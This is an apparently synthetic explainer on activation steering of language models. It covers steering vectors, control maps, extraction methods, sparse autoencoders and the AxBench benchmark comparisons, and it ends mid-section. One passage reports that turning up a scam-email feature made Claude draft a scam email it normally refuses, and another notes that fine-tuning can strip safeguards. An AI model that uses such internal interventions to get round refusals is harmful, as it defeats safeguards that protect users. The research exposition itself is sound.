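# Steering controls for neural networks: separating the control from the model's own computation

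## What a steering control is and what its parts do

A steering control lets an operator change how a trained neural network behaves by acting on its internal state while it runs. The operator uses a setting that a person can understand, such as "more formal" or "less toxic". A rule turns the setting into a change to the numbers that make up the internal state, and the network's own computation carries that change through to the output. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training, do not change.

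Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran a well-known public example of a steering control for a single day in May 2024. Earlier that week, its researchers Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* millions of recurring patterns, called features, in the internal state of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature was active on the English name of the Golden Gate Bridge, on the opening sentence of encyclopedia articles about the bridge in several other languages, and on photographs of it.

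The researchers then held this feature at ten times the highest value it had reached in the text they had used to find it. Claude usually answers questions about its physical form by saying that it has none. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that, with the feature turned up, the answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the note that announced the public demonstration, gives more examples. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it answered a request for a love story with a tale about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024), an outside user, reports asking for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

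In the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic changed a quantity that a person could name, and the model's behaviour changed in the direction that the name suggested. The behaviour also changed a good deal more than the name suggested, as the model described itself as a bridge. The method also works for features unrelated to landmarks. The same researchers found a feature that is active when the model processes a scam email. The model normally refuses to write such an email, but it drafted one when the feature was turned up far enough.

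### What there is to change

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that the network holds for a token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the list but adds to it, in two steps. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, with h for the activation of one token:

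h′ = h + Attention(h and the activations of all earlier tokens)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small network, works only on the token's own list. Because each step only adds to the activation, it acts as a running total that every layer reads and adds to, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

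A change to the residual stream can therefore pass through the remaining layers as the model computes the current token. It can also affect later tokens, because they draw on the altered activations through attention and because any word the model produces becomes part of the text it continues.

It is hard to know what to change. A single number in the list seldom represents a concept that a person could name, because each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Templeton and colleagues compared individual neurons with a random subset of the features in their dictionary of about one million. For 82% of those features, the best-matching neuron in all the preceding layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

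Most steering methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present, plus a remainder. A network could represent more concepts than it has dimensions through superposition, which uses directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of many dimensions has room for far more of these directions than it has dimensions.

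If v is a concept's direction, scaled to length one, the reading of that concept in an activation z is the projection v·z, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because concept directions are only almost perpendicular, a reading for formality may also pick up a little politeness. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, acknowledge this overlap and report that the reading is still good enough for steering.

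The bridge experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the feature on prompts where it had been inactive and got the behaviour that its label predicted. But they had picked their showcase features for having straightforward interpretations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied harder cases, using 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. A steering vector, which is a direction along which an operator pushes the activations, worked reliably when examples with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along it, and less reliably when they overlapped. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is a poor approximation to some of the behaviours that people want to control. The hypothesis therefore has to be checked separately for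 each behaviour.

### From the setting to the behaviour

Skifstad and colleagues write a steered network in a form that comes from control engineering:

z(k+1) = φ_k(z(k)) + u(k)

Here z(k) is the activation that enters layer k, taken for the token that the model is processing at the moment. The function φ_k is everything that layer k does by itself, including what attention brings in from earlier tokens. The term u(k) is the intervention, a list of numbers that the control adds to the layer's result. With every u(k) at zero, the equation describes the original network. The whole arrangement is then a chain:

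operator's setting → control map → intervention u → dynamics φ → behaviour

The designer of the control writes the control map, which is the rule that turns a setting into an intervention. The dynamics are the model's own computation, which results from training. An operator who sees only the setting and the behaviour cannot tell which part in between is responsible for a result.

In the Golden Gate case, the setting was ten times the feature's maximum value. The control map subtracted the feature's current value from this target, multiplied the feature's direction by the difference, and added the result halfway through the model's layers at every token. The dynamics were the remaining layers and then the growing text, and the behaviour was the model talking about the bridge.

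Many controls use a simpler map, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives in its standard form as h ← h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. This map adds the same push whatever the activation already holds. A map with a setpoint, a target value for the reading, adjusts the push to the current reading. If the target is β and the current reading is v·z, the smallest push that reaches the target is (β − v·z)v. That push is large when the reading is far from the target, zero when it is at the target, and negative when it is past it.

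### A network of two numbers

The difference between the control map and the dynamics is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Let the state consist of two numbers, the first of them a reading of formality. Each layer multiplies the state by the matrix

A = [[0.9, 0.2], [0, 0.8]]

The new formality reading is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.2 times the old second number, and the new second number is 0.8 times its old value. The second number has no label that an operator would recognise, but it contributes to the formality reading at every layer.

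We start from z1 = (1, 2). Without steering, one layer gives z2 = (1.3, 1.6) and the next gives z3 = (1.49, 1.28), so the final formality reading is 1.49. We now intervene once, at z2.

| Intervention at z2 | z2 after the intervention | z3 | Final formality reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1.3, 1.6) | (1.49, 1.28) | 1.49 |
| (1, 0) | (2.3, 1.6) | (2.39, 1.28) | 2.39 |
| (0, 1) | (1.3, 2.6) | (1.69, 2.08) | 1.69 |

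Adding (1, 0) raises formality by 1 at z2 and by 0.9 at the end, because the last layer keeps only nine tenths of it. Adding (0, 1) leaves the formality reading at z2 unchanged, so an operator who watched only that number would conclude that the intervention had done nothing. But one layer later, formality has risen by 0.2. The control map does not capture this rise, which comes entirely from the dynamics, through the entry 0.2 in the matrix.

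The toy example also shows why a setting differs from an intervention, since the same setting can require interventions with opposite signs. Suppose the operator asks for a formality reading of 2 at z2. From z1 = (1, 2), the reading is 1.3, so the control has to add 0.7. From z1 = (2, 2), the reading is 2.2, so the control has to subtract 0.2.

Conversely, one intervention can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a reader would call the output formal once the final reading passes 2. Adding (1, 0) to the run that starts from (1, 2) raises the final reading to 2.39, and the output becomes formal. Adding it to a run that starts from (0, 1) raises the reading from 0.34 to 1.24, and the output stays informal. Because the toy model's layers are linear, a given addition always raises the reading by the same amount, whatever the input. In a real network, the size of the rise can also vary with the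 input.

### Why the parts should stay apart

Real models show both effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed how the strength α changes the probability of each possible next token in a simplified model. As α grows, most tokens that belong to the target concept become more likely up to a peak, then less likely. The position of the peak depends on the preceding text, which suggests that different prompts need different values of α. The proofs assume a dataset much tidier than real language, but they also checked their predictions on eleven language models.

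The right push may differ even between neighbouring words. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, write replies under an instruction to be sycophantic. They then computed the activations for the same replies with and without the instruction, and found that the difference was large on some tokens and close to zero on others. Adding a constant αv at every token looks little like what the network does when it follows the instruction. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer for intervening also varies from input to input, and proposes a method that predicts the layer from the input.

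The same setting of a control can have different effects on different prompts. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on errors in computer code. They gave the model a short Python session in which a function contained a misspelled variable, and held the feature at minus five times its maximum. Instead of an error message, the model produced the result that the code would have given without the mistake. The researchers then added `>>>`, which marks a new line of input in Python, to the end of the prompt. With the feature at the same value, the model now rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though the researchers call this result delicate. An operator who had labelled the control "ignore bugs" after the first trial would have wrongly predicted the second.

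*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), presented as the first study of steering example by example, found that some concepts could not be steered at all and that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. An average over many prompts can completely hide these reversals.

The dynamics can also work against an intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the topic of a question throughout the answer. In 3.8% of cases with Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger open model, the text broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still on. The researchers identified 26 features that seemed to be involved, and setting them to zero cut the rate of repeated attempts at an answer by a quarter.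 The effect is rare and these features explain only part of it, but the result locates the resistance in the network, so the control map need not be flawed.

The model's own dynamics may also produce most of the effect. Zhu and Zhu applied a push only for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and in some runs only at that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of pushing at every token, and it did less damage to the model's general abilities. Once the push ends, u is zero, so any remaining effect must come from the altered activations that the model still uses when it computes later tokens, and from the text already written.

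The separation helps a designer fix a control that does not work as intended. If the map computes the wrong push, the designer can rewrite the map. If the push is right but the later layers distort it, measuring the same reading more carefully at the same layer will not help, and the designer has to allow for those layers or change the network.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and prompting, two older ways of changing a model's behaviour, fit into the same equation. Fine-tuning changes the weights inside φ_k by training the model further on new examples. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and adds text, whose activations reach later tokens through attention. Steering adds u without changing the weights or the text. Anthropic drew this contrast when it presented Golden Gate Claude, explaining that it had neither told the model to pretend nor retrained it.

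The line between steering and prompting is not entirely sharp. Heyman and Vandeputte's subtraction turns any prompt into an intervention, though a complicated one. Zhu and Zhu prove a result in the other direction for a single attention head, one of the units that make up attention. Under certain conditions, a suitable change to one existing token's activation gives exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. Their proof holds the surrounding activations fixed, and they do not claim that the equivalence extends to a whole model.

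Each method has drawbacks. Fine-tuning takes computing power and usually a lot of human-labelled data, and it can undo safeguards from earlier training. Prompts need little computing power or data, but hostile text in the input can override them, and for some behaviours nobody has found a wording that works consistently. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of commercial models do not have.

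So far, prompting a network has mostly given firmer control than intervening on its internals. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored both approaches from 0 to 4 on a combination of hitting the target, following the instruction and writing fluently. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, a plain prompt scored 3.10 on average, and the best of three activation methods scored 2.56. When the target was as specific as including a particular word, the prompt still scored around 3, while a steering vector built from the difference between average activations scored 0.07. An operator who can describe the target in a sentence should probably try a prompt first. The case for a steering control has to rest on two things a prompt does not offer, a strength that the operator can vary continuously and direct control over a measurable internal quantity.

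## Finding an internal quantity to steer

A designer who wants a formality control needs a direction in activation space along which formal and informal text have different activations. Moving the model's activations along that direction should also make its text more formal. Many directions meet only one of these requirements.

### From a behaviour to a set of activations

The designer starts by defining the behaviour in terms that someone else could apply to a piece of text. "Formal" could mean long words, no contractions or no jokes, and the steering vector will reflect whichever of these the examples contain. The designer then collects examples with and without the behaviour, runs both groups through the network and records the activations. An extraction method computes the steering vector from the two groups of activations. Finally, the designer chooses a layer for the intervention and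 tests the result on prompts not used in the earlier steps.

The direction will reflect every systematic difference between the two groups. If all the formal examples are business letters, the formality vector will be partly a business vector. One way to limit this is to vary only a prefix. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, took 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and asked the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts had a prefix that called up the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

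Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used labelled replies instead. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary replies to other instructions. This costs very little, but the two groups differ in author as well as concept, so a vector built from them may pick up some of GPT-4o-mini's style. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains steering vectors on the same concepts, had GPT-4o-mini write the neutral replies too, because some of the training methods it compares need matched pairs. For testing, Wu and colleagues added harder negative examples, in which a word related to the concept has a different meaning.

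Steering can succeed or fail depending on which token the activations are taken from. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with a benchmark of 512 concepts. Every prompt ended in the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. With everything else fixed, vectors made from activations at the opening marker steered 74.5% of the fears in the benchmark, while those from the closing marker steered 10.3%. A designer who had tried only the closing marker would have concluded that most fears cannot be steered. For moods, the closing marker worked better, with 99.0% steered compared with 72.5% for the opening marker.

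They fixed this by using, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attended most to the prefix. This raised the success rate over all concepts to 78.2%, from 61.3% with the best fixed token and 49.3% with the closing marker. They also gave each example a graded label based on how strongly its token attended to the prefix, and applied the push only at layers where that attention was significantly above chance. Together the three changes brought the rate to about 95%.

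Other designers try each layer in turn to choose one, or intervene at nearly all of them. They usually pick the layer and the strength based on results, so a score on the same prompts will overstate how well the control works. Wu and colleagues therefore used five instructions per concept to choose the strength and another five to measure the outcome.

### Means, components and probes

The simplest extraction method, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation without the behaviour from the average activation with it. Suppose a network holds two numbers per token, and three formal and three informal sentences give these activations:

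formal: (4, 5), (5, 3), (3, 7), with average (4, 5)

informal: (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2), with average (1, 1)

The formal average minus the informal average is (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting each activation on v gives 6.4, 5.4 and 7.4 for the formal sentences and 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6 for the informal ones. Adding 5v to each informal activation moves the informal average onto the formal average.

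Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Wu and colleagues applied it to the activations of the positive examples alone, after subtracting their average. In the toy example, the formal sentences vary most along (1, −2), which has little to do with formality. The formal activation (5, 3) and the informal activation (1, 1) have the same reading along that direction. Pooling all six activations would fix this, because the gap between the groups would then be the largest source of variation. On real activations, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between pooling and using the positives alone. A variant called linear artificial tomography takes differences between randomly paired activations, scales each to length one, and finds their principal component.

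A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations. It computes the projection h·w and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function. Training adjusts w so that the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and w scaled to length one serves as the steering vector. Training favours directions along which each group varies little, even if the two averages differ more along another direction. For the six toy activations, the classical linear discriminant, which serves much the same purpose as a probe, gives roughly (0.85, 0.53). This direction separates the groups very well, but moving the informal average 5 units along it gives about (5.2, 3.7), which is some distance from the formal sentences.

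### Recursive Feature Machines

A Recursive Feature Machine also trains a predictor on labelled activations, but the predictor can be nonlinear. It works in rounds. The designer fits a function f that predicts the label of an activation from its similarity to the training examples. At every training example x_i, the gradient ∇f(x_i) gives the direction in which the prediction would change fastest. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the n examples gives a matrix:

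M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The next round uses M to measure similarity, so that differences along directions that affected the prediction count for more. After a few rounds, the designer uses the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average, as the steering vector for that layer. If f were linear with weights w, every gradient would equal w and the method would return the probe's direction. Any advantage over a probe must therefore come from the curvature of f and the repeated rounds.

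Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published the application to language models in *Science* on 19 February 2026. They searched for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, personas and preferences for places (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*). For example, to find the concept "conspiracy theorist", they would train on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), extracting and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on a single graphics processor.

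An earlier version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), compares the method with the simpler ones. In one test, the researchers asked models to restate a Python program and steered them to write it in JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations from Recursive Feature Machines highest, while principal components produced no valid translations. The researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs by hand, and 14 worked. On translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well. In another test, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to interpret "Newton" as the American football player Cam Newton. The Recursive Feature Machine vector produced accurate answers about his career, while a vector from linear regression led the model to claim that Newton had invented baseball. These are selected examples, so they don't show how large the difference is overall.

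The method can also learn from graded labels. The same researchers trained it on product reviews rated one to five stars, and by varying the steering strength they could get lukewarm reviews as well as glowing and hostile ones. It had little advantage for reading a concept without steering. On one set of texts with made-up facts, when readings from all layers were combined, accuracy was 93.8% with Recursive Feature Machines and 93.5% with ordinary logistic probes.

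The *Science* paper also reports that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Later work on token choice makes this harder to interpret. The original recipe used the closing marker throughout, and it steered about half of the concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, steered about 95% of the same concepts in the same model, so most of the apparent limit came from the extraction. Comparing models under one fixed recipe may therefore partly measure how well the recipe suits each model. Miehling and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Bas and Novak (2025) in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that larger models are not necessarily more steerable.

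### Dictionaries of directions

All of these methods need a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind the Golden Gate demonstration, starts without one. Its encoder computes the feature values from an activation h, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

feature values a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

rebuilt activation ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets low values to zero. The matrices W and offsets b are trained to reduce the error between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active features small. Each feature has a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the activation, and a row of W_enc, which helps to detect it. Steering uses the decoder direction. A language model usually labels each feature based on texts where it is active, and an operator can search the labels for the behaviour they want. This gives thousands of candidate controls at once, but the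 operator depends on labels that describe when a feature is active and may not describe what steering along it does.

Wu and colleagues proposed a supervised alternative, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which learns one direction w for each named concept. The concept's reading at token i is h_i·w, the projection of the token's activation onto w, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method averages the k highest readings in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every token's activation. It adjusts w so that the model, with this addition, assigns a high probability to replies that contain the concept, and a penalty keeps the readings outside the top k small. The same vector is thus trained both to detect the concept and to produce it. Wu and colleagues repeated the training for about 16,000 concepts to build a dictionary as large as a sparse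 autoencoder's, with each direction's label chosen before training.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called AxBench to compare these methods. It uses 500 concepts from the labels of publicly released sparse autoencoders and tests Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. In the detection task, a method's score is the chance that its reading is higher for a text with the concept than for a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

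In the steering task, the model answers everyday instructions while the control pushes it towards the concept. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept. The prompting baseline placed a prompt written by a language model before the instruction.

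| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| Low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
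| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| Principal components | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Steering vector trained on replies | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Prompting and fine-tuning beat every steering method except ReFT-r1, which came close to them on the smaller model. Prompting also improved more than any steering method on the larger model. At layer 20, its score rose from 0.731 to 1.075, while the score for difference of means rose from 0.178 to 0.322.

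The table also shows that a quantity can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. The probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by their performance on labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. High detection scores were also easy to achieve, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

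Sparse autoencoders did poorly even though the concepts were taken from their labels, which might be expected to favour them. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic labelling, which tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. A feature with a wrong label may steer some other concept well and still score zero. An operator who has only the labels still can't use that feature to steer the intended concept.

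### Where the comparison stands now

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025, and several groups have since changed the ranking, but the prompting baseline has scored about the same. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* re-ran it on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, compared with the original 1.075. The prompts in that test averaged 93 tokens, so the steering methods are compared with a carefully written paragraph for each concept rather than a short request.

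Heyman and Vandeputte now report a steering method that beats prompting. Their method fits an intervention to the changes that a prompt makes in the activations, token by token. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the top score rose to 1.120, and they report that the method also beats prompting on Gemma-2-2B. The margin on the 9B model is small, and the method needs a working prompt to learn from. In a separate test of instruction following, steering and prompting together did better than prompting alone, though the text became less coherent in some models.

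Fine-tuning has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) applied low-rank fine-tuning to Gemma-2-2B for all 500 concepts and scored 0.914, compared with the score of about 0.64 that Wu and colleagues reported. A second trained method, called a shift adapter, scored 0.867. The paper tried several training rates and chose the rate for each concept from results on the other 499. The set-ups differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the original ranking depended heavily on tuning.

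The value of sparse autoencoders for steering is disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in reply to AxBench that they can outperform simple baselines, and applies the benchmark's ratings to Gemma-2-9B with labelled material from several Stack Exchange forums. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) searches for a change to the sparse features of the model's queries, the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens. Its targets were the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from remembering to creating. The method had the highest score on five of them; for "understand", it scored 0.950 against 0.752 for a difference-of-means vector. A difference-of-means vector scored 0.239 on the AxBench concepts, which shows how much the score depends on the target.

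On the AxBench concepts, steering with a difference of means or a feature picked by its label therefore still does much worse than a good prompt, as originally reported. The best trained interventions now do about as well as prompting and may do slightly better. All of these comparisons use Gemma 2 models from 2024, so the results may not hold for larger or newer models.

### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

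Testing a steering vector properly takes more work than extracting it, so a designer would like to know in advance whether it will work. Bas and Novak looked for a predictor across 50 behaviours, including punctuation habits, personality traits and impersonations of Marie Curie. They extracted difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 examples per behaviour, and had GPT-4.1 judge how strongly each steered reply expressed the trait. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the average trait score (r = −0.045, R² = 0.002). They concluded that designers cannot rely on easily computed vector statistics to predict whether steering will work.

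Braun had reached a more hopeful conclusion with Llama-2-7B-Chat, finding that behaviours were more reliably steerable when their difference vectors were more closely aligned with their average. Each difference vector comes from a positive example and its matching negative, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun measured alignment as the cosine between each difference and the average, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed.

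In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the test to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to measure steerability, which they defined as the slope of the line relating the strength to the model's preference for the desired answer. Average agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. They also tested a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the difference of means by the total variance within the two groups. It did slightly better overall, at 0.69 to 0.82, and the correlation stayed at 0.74 when they controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

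The toy example shows how these measures can diverge. If the informal sentences stay the same and the formal activations change to (4, 5), (11, 9) and (−3, 1), the formal average is still (4, 5). The steering vector is therefore still (3, 4), with the same length.

| | Original formal examples | New formal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Differences from the paired informal examples | (3, 4), (3, 3), (3, 5) | (3, 4), (9, 9), (−3, −1) |
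| Length of the average difference | 5 | 5 |
| Average cosine with the steering vector | 0.995 | 0.39 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5.4 | 0.56 |

In the new set, the difference for one pair points backwards, and the formal activation (−3, 1) has a lower reading than any informal one. Neither problem can be detected from the length of the average difference.

Small or noisy samples also make the measured difference look longer than it is. With n examples in each group, its expected squared length is the true squared length plus the total within-group variance divided by n. Bas and Novak saw the raw differences shrink and the steering improve as they used more examples.

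Bas and Novak describe the separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it is not entirely clear which they correlated. Either way, they measured the size of a gap, while Braun and the two later researchers measured its consistency.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Bas and Novak measured the level of the trait in free text, so a model that already showed the trait would score highly even if the vector did nothing. Their steering also badly damaged the answers, whose relevance to the question averaged 44.0 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompted models. Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai, measured how steering changed the model's choice between two given answers, which can shift even when the model's free text would be incoherent.

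The findings do not contradict each other, although Bas and Novak's conclusion is broader than their evidence. They tested one statistic, and the null result for it looks solid because, with 50 behaviours, a true correlation above about 0.25 would be hard to reconcile with the data. They did not test agreement between pairs. However, none of these studies has shown that agreement predicts success in free text, which is what most operators care about.

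Some of the correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio may come from the vector's length. If the vector is added at its full length, as is usual with this method, a longer vector gives a bigger push for the same setting, and so a steeper slope. But average agreement ignores length and predicts almost as well, so length is unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also propose a reason why agreement helps. They generated artificial activations by mixing a known concept direction with other features, then extracted a vector by the difference of means. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction, but correlated only weakly with how many other features were active. If their explanation is right, high agreement means that the vector extracted from the examples is close to the true direction. They caution that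 their evidence from real models is correlational, so some unknown factor could drive both agreement and steerability.

How well steering works also seems to depend on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak found that steering a model gave slightly higher trait scores than prompting it for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower scores for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone like Marie Curie. A prompt can call up that knowledge by naming her.

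When agreement is low, it is best to suspect the extraction before drawing conclusions about the behaviour. A designer can compute agreement in seconds for each layer and candidate token, and the gain may be large, since a different token took the fears from 10.3% to 74.5%. If agreement stays low after the designer cleans up the examples and tries other tokens, a single direction is probably unsuitable for steering that behaviour. If agreement is high, the direction is worth testing on held-out prompts, in free text and at several strengths, because the best strength varies with the context.

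## Choosing how to change that quantity

A steering vector gives a direction but doesn't specify how far to push, or whether the push should depend on what the activation already contains. Designers can choose among several control maps, which differ mainly in what they keep constant across inputs. In the formulas, z is the activation of one token at the layer where the control acts, and v is the steering vector, scaled to length one.

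### Adding a vector

z′ = z + αv

Adding αv raises the reading v·z by exactly α on every token and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The method needs only the direction v and the number α, though finding a good α takes separate measurements.

In the toy network, runs that start from (1, 2) and (3, 2) reach z2 with formality readings of 1.3 and 3.1. Adding 1 to both gives 2.3 and 4.1, so the second reading is still 1.8 higher than the first. Adding a constant therefore suits an operator who wants every reply to be somewhat more formal but still wants a letter to a judge to be more formal than a message to a friend. An operator who wants all replies to be equally formal would need a different kind of change.

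### Moving the reading to a setpoint

z′ = z + (β* − v·z)v

Here β* is the target. Because v·v = 1, the new reading is v·z + (β* − v·z) = β*, whatever the old one was. Control engineers call this kind of rule closed loop, because it uses a measurement taken during the run, and they call a fixed addition open loop.

| Start | Reading at z2 | After adding 1 | Final reading | Push to reach 2.5 | Final reading |
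|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.39 | +1.2 | 2.57 |
| (3, 2) | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.01 | −0.6 | 2.57 |

The setpoint fixes the reading only at the layer where the control acts, so runs with the same reading there can still end at different values. With the setpoint, both runs end at 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 2.57 because their second number at z2 happens to be the same, 1.6. A run from (1, 4) reaches z2 as (1.7, 3.2). A push of +0.8 brings its reading to 2.5 as well, but it ends at 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 2.89.

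Skifstad and colleagues prove that this push is the smallest change that reaches the target. Suppose another change x also brings the reading to β*. Then v·x has to equal β* − v·z, so x consists of the setpoint push plus some remainder w perpendicular to v:

x = (β* − v·z)v + w

|x|² = (β* − v·z)² + |w|²

The remainder w adds length without changing the reading, so the only shortest change has w = 0. In the toy network, (1.2, 0) and (1.2, 0.5) both raise the reading from 1.3 to 2.5, but the first has length 1.2 and the second has length 1.3. Length here is distance in activation space. Later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others, so the shortest change may not disturb the output least.

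A control that acts at many layers needs a target for each of them. Activations vary in size from layer to layer, so a reading of 5 could be extreme at one layer and ordinary at another. Skifstad and colleagues let the operator choose a single number λ and compute the target for layer k as

β*ₖ = λμₖ

where μₖ is the distance between the average activation with the behaviour and the average without it. For the three formal and three informal sentences, μ is 5, so λ = 1 gives a target of 5. If a later layer held the same pattern at four times the size, μ would be 20, and the same λ would give a target of 20.

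At λ = 1, the rule sets the reading to the difference between the average readings of the formal and informal sentences. Those averages are 6.4 and 1.4, so the rule sets the reading to 5, and reaching the formal average requires λ = 1.28. Setting λ = 1 gives the formal average only when the average reading without the behaviour is zero, so λ has to be calibrated like any other strength.

Skifstad and colleagues then multiply the push by a matrix that accounts for the later layers. The setpoint rule alone suits an operator who wants a particular level of a behaviour regardless of the input, but it assumes that every token should have the same reading. Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction changes some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, which counts against applying the rule to every token.

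### Clamping a feature

z′ = z + (c − a)d

Here a is the current value of a sparse autoencoder feature, c is the value the operator wants, and d is the feature's decoder direction. Anthropic used this map on a Golden Gate Bridge feature. The map resembles the setpoint rule, except that it measures a with the encoder vector and pushes along a different vector, d, from the decoder.

The clamp can miss its target because pushing by one unit along the steering direction d need not raise the encoder's value by one. It raises the value by e·d, where e is the feature's row in the encoder. If e·d is 0.8 and the operator wants to raise the feature from 2 to 12, the control pushes by 10, but the encoder's value rises only to 10. The advantage of a separate encoder is that, unlike a plain projection, it can learn to discount features that overlap with the wanted one.

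Clamping makes sense when the designer has a dictionary with a suitable feature but no labelled examples. Setting c to zero turns the feature off wherever it is active and changes nothing on other tokens, where a is already zero.

### Removing a direction by projection

z′ = z − (v·z)v

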